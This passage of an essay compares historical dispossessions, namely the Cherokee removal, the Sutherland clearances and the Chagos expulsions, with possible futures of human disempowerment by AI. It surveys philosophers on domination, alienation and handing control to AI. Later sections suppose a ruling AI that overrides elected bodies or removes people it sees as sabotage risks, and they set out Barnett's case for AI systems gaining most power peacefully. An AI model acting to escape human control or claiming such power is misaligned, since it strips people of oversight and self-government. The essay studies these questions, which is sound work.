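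The Cherokee once had more bargaining power. While Britain and Spain competed with the United States for influence in the Southeast, all three had reason to seek Cherokee support. Several hundred Cherokee fought alongside Andrew Jackson against a faction of the Creek in 1814. Britain made peace the next year, and Spain soon gave up Florida. After that, the United States no longer needed Cherokee soldiers or had to worry that they would fight for another power. The cotton planters did not need Cherokee workers either, because enslaved people did the work.

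The Cherokee won in court. Georgia had imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary, for living in Cherokee country without a state license, and he appealed to the US Supreme Court. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Chief Justice John Marshall described the Cherokee nation as a distinct community "in which the laws of Georgia can have no force". Georgia kept Worcester in prison until January 1833 and continued its lottery. The Court had no troops to enforce its ruling, and Jackson, who was by then president and shared Georgia's aims, did not want to use federal troops against the state.

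In December 1835, Jackson's government got a treaty from a small group of Cherokee who had no authority to sign it. The Treaty of New Echota exchanged all Cherokee land in the East for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. John Ross, the elected principal chief, sent Congress a protest with more than 15,000 names. The Senate approved the treaty by 31 votes to 15, and it would have failed if one supporter had voted against it.

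In 1838 about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen rounded up the Cherokee who had not left and held them in camps. Most of the Cherokee then traveled overland, many through the winter. In all, around 16,000 people moved west, and the traditional estimate is that 4,000 of them died. The demographer Russell Thornton argued in *Cherokee Population Losses during the Trail of Tears* (1984) that twice that number would not be unreasonable for the whole period of removal.

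Greed for land and gold explains much of this, but racial ideology helped determine whose land the state could take. Georgia gave away Cherokee land by lottery but did not do the same with white farmers' property. The federal surplus did not protect the Cherokee, and it made the treaty and the soldiers easier to pay for.

The House of Representatives nearly rejected the Indian Removal Act of 1830, passing it by 102 votes to 97. Slave states held roughly twenty extra seats because the Constitution counted three-fifths of the people they enslaved toward representation. Without those seats, the bill might have failed. Some of those who had to carry out the policy also disliked it. General John Wool, who commanded the troops in Cherokee country in 1836 and 1837, tried to stop settlers from seizing Cherokee property. Alabama's government complained, Wool asked for another post, and the army assigned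 other officers to complete the removal.

### The Sutherland estate

Unlike the Cherokee, who were a separate nation, the tenants of the Sutherland estate in northern Scotland were British subjects, and many of their families had lived in the same valleys for generations. Elizabeth, Countess of Sutherland, owned most of the county. Her husband, the Marquess of Stafford, whom the diarist Charles Greville called a "leviathan of wealth", drew a huge income from English land and a share of a canal's profits.

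The tenants kept cattle and grew oats and potatoes. In the early nineteenth century, sheep farmers from further south offered much more rent than the tenants could pay. Suppose the families in one valley produce £1,000 of food and cattle a year and need £800 of it to live. They can pay at most £200 in rent. If a sheep farm in the same valley produces only £900 but needs only £150 for its few shepherds, the farmer can pay up to £750. Clearing the valley reduces output by £100 but could raise the landlord's income by £550. The landlord counts the tenants' living as a cost, so removing them can be profitable even if it shrinks the economy.

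The historian T. M. Devine estimates that the estate's managers moved between 6,000 and 10,000 people out of the inland valleys between 1807 and 1821. Most went to small plots on the coast. The managers made many of these plots too small to live on so that the tenants would have to take up fishing or other paid work.

The family had once wanted the tenants' sons as soldiers. In 1799 and 1800 the Countess raised a regiment from the estate, and tenant families understood that a son's service would secure their holding. But they rented from year to year, so no court would enforce that understanding. In 1813 the people of Kildonan drove off the men who had come to inspect their land for sheep, and sent a representative to London to plead for them. The estate called in soldiers. Britain's need for recruits in its continuing war with Napoleon did not protect the tenants, just as the need for next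 year's harvest did not save Bengal's farm laborers. The tenants could not vote the government out either, since all of Scotland had fewer than 5,000 voters.

Some of the people who managed the clearances gained from them personally. Patrick Sellar, who collected rents for the estate and organized evictions, leased a large sheep farm in Strathnaver for himself. In 1814 he evicted the people who lived there, and his men burned houses. Witnesses said a bedridden woman of nearly a hundred had been in one of the houses and died a few days later. In 1816 a jury of mostly landowners acquitted Sellar of culpable homicide, and the local magistrate who had arrested him lost his post.

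It is less clear that the family did it for the money. James Loch, who ran its estates, later said that the family had received "not one sixpence of rent" from the county between 1811 and 1833 and had sent more than £60,000 there. Loch was defending his employers, but the estate did spend heavily on roads, harbors and new villages. He and the family believed in "improvement", the doctrine that modern farming and industry would make land and people more productive. They thought the move would be good for the tenants and saw resistance as ignorance. A poorer landlord might have wanted the higher rent more, but could not have afforded to reorganize a county.

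The Staffords' case suggests that a little kindness from the strong may not be enough to protect weaker groups. The Staffords had some concern for their tenants' welfare and spent a good deal on it, but they did not think the tenants were entitled to decide what that welfare consisted of.

The tenants' descendants eventually gained security. In the 1880s Highland tenants refused to pay rent and occupied land, and the government sent gunboats to Skye. A reform in 1884 gave many of them the vote, and the next year they helped elect several members of Parliament who supported their cause. The Crofters Holdings Act of 1886 protected small tenants from eviction and let an official commission set their rents. These protections lasted, but they came some seventy years after the largest clearances and did not return the inland valleys.

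### The Chagos Islands

The Chagos Islands lie in the middle of the Indian Ocean, and Britain governed them until 1965 as part of its colony of Mauritius. The islanders were mostly descendants of enslaved Africans whom planters had brought to work on coconut plantations. In 1964 Britain and the United States began planning a military base on Diego Garcia, the largest island. The American government did not want the base to depend on a newly independent country, so Britain separated the islands from Mauritius and created a new colony, the British Indian Ocean Territory.

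Under the United Nations Charter, Britain would have to report on a territory with a settled population and take that population's interests into account. British officials avoided these obligations by pretending that there was no such population. A judgment by the Supreme Court of the British Indian Ocean Territory, *Mandarin & Ors v HM Commissioner for the British Indian Ocean Territory* (2026), quotes the internal papers at length. In one, an official recommended "a policy of 'quiet disregard'". A minute of June 1966 explained that recognizing permanent inhabitants would imply a population "whose democratic rights will have to be safeguarded". Another paper that year said the aim was to get some rocks with "no indigenous population except seagulls".

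These officials understood the law well, and it led them to deny that the islanders belonged there, which made expelling them easier.

*That's When the Nightmare Started*, a 2023 report by Human Rights Watch, describes how the authorities expelled the islanders. From 1967 they barred islanders from returning after a holiday or medical treatment in Mauritius. Ships also brought food less often. In January 1971 administrators told everyone left on Diego Garcia to go, and had the islanders' dogs killed. Some families moved to other islands in the group, which the authorities also cleared between June 1972 and 1973. The territory's website puts the number removed at between 1,400 and 1,700, while Human Rights Watch says it may have been as many as 2,000. Most ended up in Mauritius or the Seychelles, many in extreme poverty.

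The plantations needed the islanders' work, but once Britain bought out the plantation companies, the islanders had little they could withhold. Britain also paid the Mauritian government. The United States gave Britain a $14 million discount on Polaris nuclear missiles, according to Beyond Nuclear International's *Bartered for a nuclear discount* (2023). The discount came to between $7,000 and $10,000 for each person expelled, but the islanders received nothing at first. Britain later made two small payments for those in Mauritius and none for those in the Seychelles. To get the money, people had to sign or thumbprint a document that gave up their right to return, written in English, which many could not read.

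The two governments also took much more than the base required. Human Rights Watch's *The Injustice in Chagos Continues* (2026) reports that the base covers at most half of Diego Garcia. Île du Coin, about 135 miles away, once had a church and an administrative center but remains uninhabited. None of the Chagossians the organization interviewed wanted the base to close, and they would have liked the chance to work there. But neighbors can cause trouble, and the governments could easily remove about two thousand people who had no army and no votes.

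Letting them return would have been cheap too. A study for the British government by the consulting firm KPMG put the highest cost at about £500 million, or about 0.025% of what Britain produced in a year. In 2016 the government refused to allow it, citing cost and security.

### Where the Chagossians' claims stand

The Chagossians have won several court cases but could not keep what they won. In 2000 a British court ruled that the 1971 law behind the expulsion was invalid. The government accepted the ruling and let the Chagossians return to every island except Diego Garcia, but gave them no money to rebuild, so nobody could settle on those islands. In 2004 it banned them again through an Order in Council, a way of making law that does not need Parliament's approval.

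Judges struck down the new ban in 2006. The Court of Appeal agreed the next year, describing returning home as "one of the most fundamental liberties known to human beings", according to JURIST's *UK court upholds right of return for Indian Ocean islanders* (2007). In 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restored the ban by three votes to two. The government had relied on a study that found resettlement would be too expensive in the long run. Documents that cast doubt on the study later emerged, but in 2016 the Supreme Court declined to reopen the case, with two judges dissenting.

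In February 2026, four Chagossians sailed to Île du Coin without permits and set up camp. On 31 March the territory's chief justice, James Lewis, struck down the ban and canceled the notices ordering them to leave. Le Mauricien's *L'expulsion du PM fantôme et consorts de l'île du Coin validée* reported that the territory's Court of Appeal reversed his decision on 12 November. The group said it would stay on the island, and its allies in London were considering an appeal to the Privy Council, the final court for British territories, or a new case in England.

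Mauritius, which has a seat at the United Nations, has made more progress than the islanders. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain had acted unlawfully when it separated the islands from Mauritius. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty that would give Mauritius sovereignty over them. Britain would keep control of Diego Garcia for at least 99 years and pay at least £120 million a year, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026). KPMG's highest estimate of the cost of the islanders' return is little more than four years of this rent.

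Prospect's *British Foreign Policy* notes that the treaty offers the Chagossians a £40 million trust fund. The treaty would also let Mauritius resettle them on the islands other than Diego Garcia. Human Rights Watch objects that it neither guarantees their return nor mentions reparations. The largest group of islanders still supports the treaty, which it sees as the only practical way back. Others, including the four on Île du Coin, want the islands to stay British.

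The treaty has stalled. The American government welcomed it, but President Donald Trump turned against it in January 2026, and the bill to implement it ran out of time in May. In September Britain's defense secretary said the agreement could not go ahead without American support. The British government called long-term control of Diego Garcia "the entire basis" for the agreement in an answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026). It has rejected a separate bill that would recognize the Chagossians' right to decide their own future, as Llewelyn (2026) reported in *Draft law to 'end fog of uncertainty' over Chagos Islands rejected*. The House of Lords has postponed its detailed examination of that bill from 1 December to 2027, according to allAfrica's *Chagos* (2026).

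Mauritius won its treaty by offering Britain and the United States what they most wanted, a secure base with Mauritian consent. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) argues that this also tied the country's sovereignty to the changing priorities of great powers. The Chagossians have less to offer, because the two governments already have the base and the islanders cannot take it away.

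### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain did not provide £500 million for the Chagossians, but it once accepted far larger losses to help people who had no way to repay it. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52% of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and Britain then spent sixty years pressing other countries to end theirs. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that this cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year. About 5,000 British people died, mostly sailors who caught tropical diseases. Kaufmann and Pape calculate that British efforts ended roughly 80% of the trade.

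Only a small part of the 1.8% was government spending on the campaign. The navy, the courts and the diplomats together cost about 0.05% of national income. Much more came from business that Britain gave up, above all supplying slave traders and exporting to its own sugar colonies, whose share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850. The total therefore depends on an estimate of what Britain would have earned if it had kept that business, and people usually find it easier to forgo a profit than to hand over money they already have. But British consumers did pay some of the cost directly. Higher sugar prices alone cost them about 0.24% of national income, close to the 0.23% that rich countries gave in aid with no commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996.

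In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slave owners in the colonies, and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Britain later treated the Chagos plantation companies and their workers similarly. Even a generous policy can compensate only the losses that existing law recognizes.

Kaufmann and Pape attribute the campaign mainly to religion and domestic politics. Its core supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who believed that God would punish the nation for slavery and other corruption. The three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 3.5% of English adults in 1807 and 6% by the mid-1830s. But the two main parties were often so evenly matched that this minority could decide which governed, which gave politicians who cared little about slavery a reason to go along with the campaign.

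Research by Gwee and Tan, described in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), puts less weight on bargaining between parties. They found that ideology was the main reason members of Parliament voted to keep the naval patrols when others tried to end them. Both explanations can be right, since somebody had to believe in the cause before others could gain by supporting it. But disapproval alone had achieved little. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about the origins of abolition, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown stresses that many people who saw slavery as evil did nothing about it.

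Enslaved people also had some power. A revolt in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 involved tens of thousands of them and probably hastened emancipation in the British colonies. But the revolt cannot explain why Britain kept chasing Brazilian slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape find no material gain large enough to explain the policy, which damaged relations with France and the United States.

The campaign is strong evidence that a dominant power can make large sacrifices for people who have almost no influence over it. But the moral concern behind it was narrow. Parliament abolished the slave trade the same year the large Sutherland clearances began. In November 1852 the Countess's daughter-in-law Harriet, the second Duchess of Sutherland, hosted a meeting in London to launch a women's appeal against American slavery. Early the next year Karl Marx responded with a newspaper article about her family's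 treatment of its tenants.

### A promise that a court enforced

The Cherokee also got something back, though much later. The treaty that removed them promised that their new western land would never become part of a state without their consent. Congress broke this promise too. Starting in the 1890s, it divided the tribes' common land into individual plots, many of which soon passed to white buyers, and in 1907 it made the whole area part of the state of Oklahoma.

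In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had never abolished the reservation of the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, another people expelled from the Southeast. Justice Neil Gorsuch began his opinion, "On the far end of the Trail of Tears was a promise." The next year Oklahoma's highest criminal court applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee reservation. The state lost the power to prosecute Native Americans for most crimes there, and the Cherokee Nation greatly expanded its courts and police.

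Oklahoma opposed the ruling fiercely but obeyed it, which Georgia had not done in 1832. Since then, Native Americans had gained citizenship and the vote, and the federal government would no longer let a state ignore the Supreme Court. The stakes were also lower, because the Cherokee recovered authority over many criminal cases but no one had to give up a farm or house. In 2022 the Court restored some of Oklahoma's authority by letting it prosecute non-Natives who commit crimes against Native people on reservations.

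The stronger party's wealth explains very little of the difference between these recoveries and the dispossessions. Britain's average income was many times higher in 2016 than in 1807. Relative to national income, the single payment the Chagossians were asking for was about one-seventieth of the yearly cost of the campaign against the slave trade. The Chagossians had sympathizers, but no British government depended on their votes. The Dissenters could help bring down a government, and by 1886 the Highland tenants could elect their own members of Parliament.

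Courts protected the weak only when the officials who controlled the police and army were willing to obey the rulings. A favorable judgment helped much less if the losing side could change the law, as the British government did in 2004, or ignore the court.

How much the powerful stood to lose by giving way also mattered, but it did not decide every case. The lasting gains in Oklahoma and Sutherland left most existing owners in place. Yet Britain ended its slave trade even though doing so was extremely expensive, and kept the Chagossians off the outer islands when letting them live there would have been cheap.

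### How far the comparison with AI goes

Carvalho calls colonialism's devastation of indigenous societies the closest precedent for the worst outcome he considers. He thinks people who cannot compete with AI might stop learning difficult skills and have fewer successful people to learn from, until human abilities decline. He compares this to how colonized peoples, besides having their land stolen, became estranged from their own cultures as foreign technology disrupted their lives.

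The Cherokee case does not fit this account well. The Cherokee had successfully adopted writing, a constitution and commercial farming, and Georgia took their land anyway. Epidemics also did much of the damage to indigenous societies. Smallpox may have killed half of the Cherokee in the late 1730s, and Carvalho's argument includes nothing comparable to an epidemic.

A more basic problem is that historians write about dispossessions that happened, and few write about the years when a powerful country left a weaker neighbor alone, such as those in which France did not annex Monaco. Kaufmann and Pape likewise chose the slave trade campaign because it was the most expensive moral effort they could find. The three dispossessions and the one campaign can show that wealth does not guarantee restraint and that power does not rule out sacrifice, but they cannot show how often powerful groups restrain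 themselves or make sacrifices.

But even a small yearly risk of dispossession adds up over time. If a stronger party has a 1% chance of taking its neighbor's land each year, independent of other years, the chance that the neighbor still has its land after a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The guarantee in the Treaty of Holston lasted nearly forty years before Congress passed the Removal Act. With a low yearly risk, most small countries could be at peace at any given time, and many could still eventually lose their land. People who depended on AI or its owners would need the arrangement to last for their own lifetimes and those of their descendants.

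Scarcity of land only partly explains these three cases. This weakens the optimist's best reply, which is that they were conflicts over a scarce resource and AI would make such conflicts pointless. The United States had far more land for sale than the Cherokee owned, and the Marquess of Stafford already had more money than almost anyone in Britain. The stronger parties wanted a particular place or, in Sutherland, a different use for land they already owned. Britain and the United States could not have made another Diego Garcia in the same location, however rich they became.

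Advanced technology might still make particular places matter less. A machine that could work equally well in orbit or in a desert would have little reason to prefer farmland in Georgia. The danger would be greater while AI still depended on sites with power lines, cooling water and chip factories, many of which have people living nearby. But even if AI no longer needed those sites, people would be safe only from a party whose sole motive was to use the land. The outer Chagos Islands had almost no military use, yet officials who did not want neighbors removed the islanders anyway. An AI worried about sabotage might reason in the same way, even if it had abundant sunlight elsewhere.

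The stronger parties were also all human. Racism, pride and the wish to own a bigger farm than one's father had motivated much of what they did, and an AI need not have any of these motives. Nor would it necessarily share the religious convictions that sustained the campaign against the slave trade. If people remained subject to human owners of AI, the historical cases would apply fairly directly, including the encouraging ones. Owners could also delegate the unpleasant work, as the Countess of Sutherland did. An obedient AI system would not enrich itself at the tenants' expense, as a human agent like Sellar could, or delay carrying out its orders, as a general like Wool could.

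Less of this history applies to a ruling AI system, but the arithmetic of the Sutherland estate still would. Any party that counted people's upkeep only as a cost would gain by replacing them once another use of the same resources left a larger surplus, whatever it felt about them. A party that valued people's lives for their own sake would calculate differently, but the Staffords valued their tenants' lives to some extent and still moved them.

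Carvalho also mentions a milder precedent, the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors. After the revolution of 1868, the new government armed conscripted peasants with modern rifles, and the samurai's skill with the sword lost its military value. The government at first kept paying their hereditary stipends, which took up roughly a third of its revenue. In 1876 it replaced the stipends with bonds that paid most samurai much less, and banned samurai from wearing their swords in public. Greater abundance might have helped here, because a richer government would have had less reason to cut the payments. Some former samurai did well as officials, teachers and businessmen. Others rebelled in 1877, and the conscripts defeated them within eight months.

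## What people would lack if they were fed, housed and safe

The Cherokee, the Sutherland tenants and the Chagossians lost their homes and livelihoods, so the stronger party clearly wronged them. The future that optimists predict is harder to judge. Critics think that even if AI systems or their owners gave everyone a comfortable home, excellent medical care and plenty to do, and never took any of it away, people would still lack something important. They disagree about what it is.

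### The slave of a kindly master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit considers a slave whose kind master never beats him, gives him few orders and lets him spend his days as he likes. Pettit thinks freedom must mean more than an absence of interference, because by that definition this slave is almost completely free, even though he does what he wants only with his master's permission. The master could change his mind tomorrow, and the slave could do nothing about it.

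Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to consider the interests and opinions of the people subject to it. A master who considers them every day out of kindness still has arbitrary power, because nothing forces him to do so.

Pettit thinks the kindly master dominates people even if he never interferes with them, while a tax office that interferes every year need not, provided that taxpayers control the state. He wants laws that apply to officials too, several separate centers of power, some laws that a bare majority cannot change, and forums where anyone can contest a decision. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he adds that citizens should share equally in controlling the government, and that their control should be strong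 enough for people who lose a vote to attribute the loss to bad luck rather than someone's ill will.

Pettit also requires that popular control not depend on the government's willingness to accept it, and for this he relies on people's readiness to resist a government that ignores them. If automated police made resistance hopeless, officials might still respect election results, but only because they, or whoever ran the police, chose to. So on Pettit's account, people could lose some of their freedom before any election was canceled.

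Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two other philosophers of freedom, reply that probability adequately explains what is wrong with slavery. In their view, a slave is unfree because the master is likely to punish many of the things the slave might do. If the chance of interference were negligible, the slave would lose almost no freedom. This matters for AI because engineers might one day have good evidence that a system was extremely unlikely to turn on people. Suppose one household has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of losing everything in an earthquake, and another has the same chance of losing everything because an AI decides to take it. Carter and Kramer would see little difference between the two households, while Pettit would say that only the second lives at somebody's mercy.

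The slave example is probably persuasive partly because of what happened to real slaves. In Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Tom has two kind owners. One sells him to pay a debt, and the other dies before signing the papers that would free him. An AI that could not die, go bankrupt or change its mind would be safer than either owner, and it is hard to say how much its unused power would matter.

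### Equality between people

Elizabeth Anderson argues in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that equality concerns how people relate to one another as well as what they have. She was criticizing philosophers who thought justice meant compensating people for bad luck. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends checks with letters explaining to the disabled, the untalented and the ugly why they qualify. The letters would be insulting even if the checks were generous.

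Anderson wants to abolish relationships in which some people look down on others, count their interests for less, or command them without having to answer to them. She cares about goods because people need them to live as equals, which for her means being able to function as human beings, as participants in production and as citizens. A universal high income would easily meet bodily needs. It would not give anyone a say in government, and full automation would end most people's part in production.

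That last loss is a problem for Anderson's theory, because she bases some of what people owe one another on the fact that they produce things together. A surgeon can operate only because other people clean the hospital and grow the food. The owner of a fully automated estate would not depend on anyone in this way. Anderson could still appeal to equal citizenship, but she would have lost one of her arguments for it.

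Her view counts most heavily against rule by the owners of AI, since a few thousand owners supporting billions of dependents would be a familiar kind of class system. An AI that treated all humans alike would leave them equal to one another, and it is less clear whether ranking below a machine is degrading. Few people feel humiliated because a chess program can beat them, but a ruling AI would also have power over them, such as the power to decide where they live.

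### Power over people and power to do things

In relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, so they seem to both gain and lose power. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, separates two meanings of "power". *Power over* somebody is the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do. *Power to* is the capacity to do a wide range of things, above all to build a good life.

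Power over others can be harmless. A basketball coach decides when the team trains and who plays where, but the players agree to this and benefit from it. Bales uses the word *domination* only for illegitimate power over others. He uses *incapacitation* for people's loss of the capacity to build good lives, and *disenfranchisement* for humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilization. In these terms, relative disempowerment is disenfranchisement without incapacitation, and it may or may not involve domination.

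The hopeful argument about abundance holds for the power to do things, because one party can gain it without anyone else losing it. Bales gives the example of a researcher who gets rich by curing cancer while the patients gain years of life. But power over others always requires someone to be subject to it, and one party's share of influence over a joint decision can grow only if another's shrinks. A family whose income tripled could buy a much better telescope but would have no say in whether satellites filled the sky.

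Whether AI systems would also dominate people depends on how much control they had. If they ran the main military and economic systems and could ignore human pressure, Bales thinks they would plausibly dominate people in Pettit's sense even if they never used their power. He allows for an exception if AI systems that cared about people built institutions to restrain other AI systems.

He is less sure that AI systems would actively use such power. To do so, they would have to be strong enough to control people but weak enough to gain from human work or be threatened by human interference. A much stronger system might leave people alone. For Pettit, people would still be dominated in that case, because the system could interfere with them at will.

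Bales mostly sets aside whether these losses are bad. He points out that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from a democracy losing it.

### Three ways an AI could provide for people

An AI that could withdraw its support at will would be the master of a great many people, even if it were kind. The philosopher Robert Sparrow's article *Friendly AI will still be our master* argues that people would be the pets of such a system however well it treated them. People would also have reason to act like courtiers and tell the AI what it likes to hear, because their comfort would depend on its goodwill. If the AI read everything, they would need to take care to please it in whatever they wrote.

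An AI bound by rules that people can change is much closer to Pettit's ideal. Suppose an elected assembly decides how to divide the national income, the AI makes the payments, and courts can order it to correct them. The AI could be far more capable than any human and still not dominate anybody. But the assembly has to be able to enforce its decisions. If it votes to double payments to disabled people, and the AI controls the bank accounts and the police, the payments will double only if the AI chooses to comply. A long record of carrying out decisions it had advised against would be reassuring, though an AI might comply for years and then refuse when something it cared about was at stake.

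People who can change the rules can also use them against one another. For example, 60% of people could vote to stop supporting the other 40%, and the AI would carry out the order. This is why Pettit wants courts and rules that a simple majority cannot change.

An AI's founders could permanently guarantee every person a home, food and medical care, and build the system so that neither it nor any later government could change or break the guarantee. Such a rule would have protected the Kuwaitis who lost their citizenship. Germany's constitution has a more modest version, which forbids any amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. Its drafters included it because they remembered how parliament had handed its powers to Hitler.

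An AI that could not break its rules would have no arbitrary power, so it is hard to call it a master. But everyone born after the rules were set would live under decisions they had no part in and could never revise. Thomas Jefferson raised this problem in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every law should expire after that long. By his figures, a charter that lasted five centuries would span about 26 such periods.

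Someone also has to interpret the rules. A guarantee of "adequate housing" may mean something very different in 300 years. If the AI decides what it means, the AI regains some of its discretion, whereas if a human court decides, people can change the rules after all. A sensible charter would probably fix only the basic guarantees and leave the rest open to revision. Even then, someone would need the power to overrule the AI if it read the guarantees too narrowly.

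### An economy that nobody steers

In all three arrangements, a single system provides for people. But many competing companies run by AI might do so instead, and none of them could change the direction of the economy without going out of business. Philosophers disagree about whether people would then be dominated, because it is hard to identify who would be dominating them.

Pettit holds that only an agent, whether a person or an organization, can dominate. The Marxist writers William Clare Roberts, Søren Mau and Alyssa Battistoni disagree. They argue, in different ways, that the market dominates everyone, including capitalists, who must cut costs even when they would prefer not to, or their businesses will fail.

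In her 2026 lecture *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli argues that owning a factory gives nobody power unless investors think it will be profitable. She is responding to the claim that owners dominate workers simply by owning the machines, as masters dominate slaves. In the 1980s, factory owners in the American Rust Belt still owned their plants, but the plants were no longer worth running. Cordelli considers investment a form of rule because it determines which industries grow and which towns decline.

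But nobody in particular rules. Investors compete with one another, hold assets as different as oil shares and wind farms, and have no procedure for making joint decisions. Many are ordinary workers with pensions, whose savings may benefit from the same cost-cutting that threatens their jobs. Cordelli calls this "the rule of none" and denies that it is domination, because there is no dominating will and nobody has a lower status than anyone else.

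She thinks the real problem is alienation, which means that people cannot see their society as something they made together, or endorse it as an expression of what they value. To show that alienation can be wrong even when there is no wrongdoer, she imagines handing all major decisions to a computer that is transparent, trustworthy and responsive to reasons. People would have nothing to fear from it, but they would not be shaping their own lives, and she expects that they would feel powerless and detached.

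Cordelli notes that they would feel no need to ingratiate themselves, which suggests a rough way to tell domination from alienation. Flattering a master may help, but flattering a market or an incorruptible computer does not. An AI that adjusted each person's income according to what they wrote online would therefore dominate them, while an automated economy that ignored them would alienate them.

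If Cordelli is right, people in an economy that nobody steers would not strictly be subordinate to anyone, but they would be just as stuck. People can restrain a dominating party with courts and vetoes, but to fix an economy that nobody steers, they would need an institution able to steer it. Cordelli proposes democratic control of investment, though such an institution could itself come to dominate people. She also observes that a state with the power to change the system would dominate people by failing to change it. The same would presumably be true of an AI powerful enough to redirect the economy.

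One implication of her argument helps the optimists. She is describing existing capitalism, so if she is right, most people are already alienated, yet many of them seem to find their lives worth living.

### Whether a good guardian would be better

Someone who thinks only welfare matters will ask what this freedom is for. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a view she found common among AI researchers in San Francisco, who call it *handover*, in which humanity gives control of its future to a benevolent AI. By her reading of a recent essay by Scott Alexander, he would prefer to let a godlike and fully aligned AI choose its own direction, and asks why people should not simply tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

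The case for handing control to AI is stronger than it may sound. About 60 million people die every year. If a handover made treatments that could prevent half of those deaths available ten years sooner, it would save 300 million lives. Anyone who would refuse a handover on principle has to explain why self-government is worth that many lives.

Teslo objects that it is unclear how people could establish that an AI was benevolent, and that most of humanity has not consented to living under one. A supporter of self-government can also deny that people face this choice, because an AI could develop the treatments without governing anybody, just as a hospital can cure patients without running the country. Letting the AI govern would save more lives only where people would make worse decisions than the AI and refuse its advice, as they well might on vaccines or wars.

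John Stuart Mill argued from welfare itself in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He asked what sort of people would develop under a perfectly good despot who managed everything for them, and thought their minds and characters would weaken from lack of use.

Nursing homes provide a little evidence that people who are fed, housed and fairly safe still benefit from having responsibility for their own lives. In 1976 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin reported an experiment with 91 residents of a home in Connecticut. Staff told the residents of one floor that they were responsible for themselves, offered each of them a plant to look after, and let them choose which night to watch a film. Residents of another floor were told that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses watered their plants. After three weeks, the residents with more responsibility were happier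 and more active. Eighteen months later, 7 of 47 had died, compared with 13 of 44 on the other floor, but this is weak evidence because a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

Richard Schulz studied 40 residents of a retirement home who received visits from students. Residents who chose when the visits happened did better than those whose visitors came at random times, but so did residents who merely knew the schedule in advance. After the visits ended, both of these groups declined sharply.

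These small studies suggest that people benefit from some control over their daily lives, or at least from knowing what to expect. A considerate AI could provide both. The studies give no reason to think that people need to control the direction of civilization to be happy. However, Schulz's follow-up suggests that losing control may be worse than never having had it, which would matter most for the first generation after a handover.

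### Whether AI systems deserve a share

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, which he defends on moral grounds. In the peaceful kind, people keep their rights and property while AI systems gradually acquire most of the wealth, prestige and decision-making power. Individuals might still prosper, as many aristocrats did during the Industrial Revolution.

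Barnett thinks it is wrong to deny freedom to a sophisticated mind because of what it is made of. Parents do not object when their children grow up and become more powerful than they are. Most people would be horrified by a plan to engineer human children who existed only to serve their parents. The law would protect these children from cruelty but give them none of the freedoms of an adult, and their parents could rewrite any wishes the children developed for themselves. Barnett sees the usual goal of making AI serve human preferences as uncomfortably similar.

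If AI systems matter morally, it is hard to defend giving humans a large share of influence. If there were 8 billion people and 792 billion AI minds with equal claims, people's fair share would be 1%. In practice, it would be difficult to decide who counted. Nobody knows whether any AI has experiences or preferences that matter, and a company that could create a billion voters overnight by copying a program could win any election. Barnett accepts that unfamiliar minds call for caution, but he sees this as a practical reason to go slowly, not to keep AI in service permanently.

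Barnett's argument supports a smaller share for humans, which is different from subordination. A group that makes up 1% of a well-run democracy has very little influence, but its members can vote, sue and hold office on the same terms as everyone else. The peaceful future he describes also depends on AI systems not subverting the law. If AI systems can be unfree, Pettit's reasoning also implies that a human who owns them and can delete them at any time is their master, even if he treats them kindly.

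### How much influence people have now

People already live well under institutions they barely influence. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners who cannot vote there, and many chose to move there.

The political philosopher Thomas Simpson raises a related objection to Pettit. Any large enough group of citizens could gang up on a neighbor and overwhelm the police. If domination means merely being exposed to power that others could use, then everybody is dominated everywhere, and no constitution can prevent it. Pettit's defenders can answer that a crowd has to organize before it can act, while a master can act immediately. That answer is reasonable for human crowds, but it gives people little reason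 to feel safe from AI systems that could coordinate in seconds.

Pensioners who vote also have more influence than their individual odds of deciding an election suggest, because the votes of millions of other pensioners help protect each one's pension. Most of the foreigners in Dubai have another country to go to. Someone living under a worldwide AI government would have neither protection.

These replies show that influence helps keep people safe, but not that it would still matter if their safety were certain, as the optimists' best case assumes. To object to that case, the critics have to say that being at another's mercy, or having no part in shaping one's society, is bad in itself. Pettit and Cordelli believe this, and a person who values only welfare can consistently disagree. But people would have to decide whether to hand over control before they knew whether they would get the best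 case.

### The dispute of November 2026

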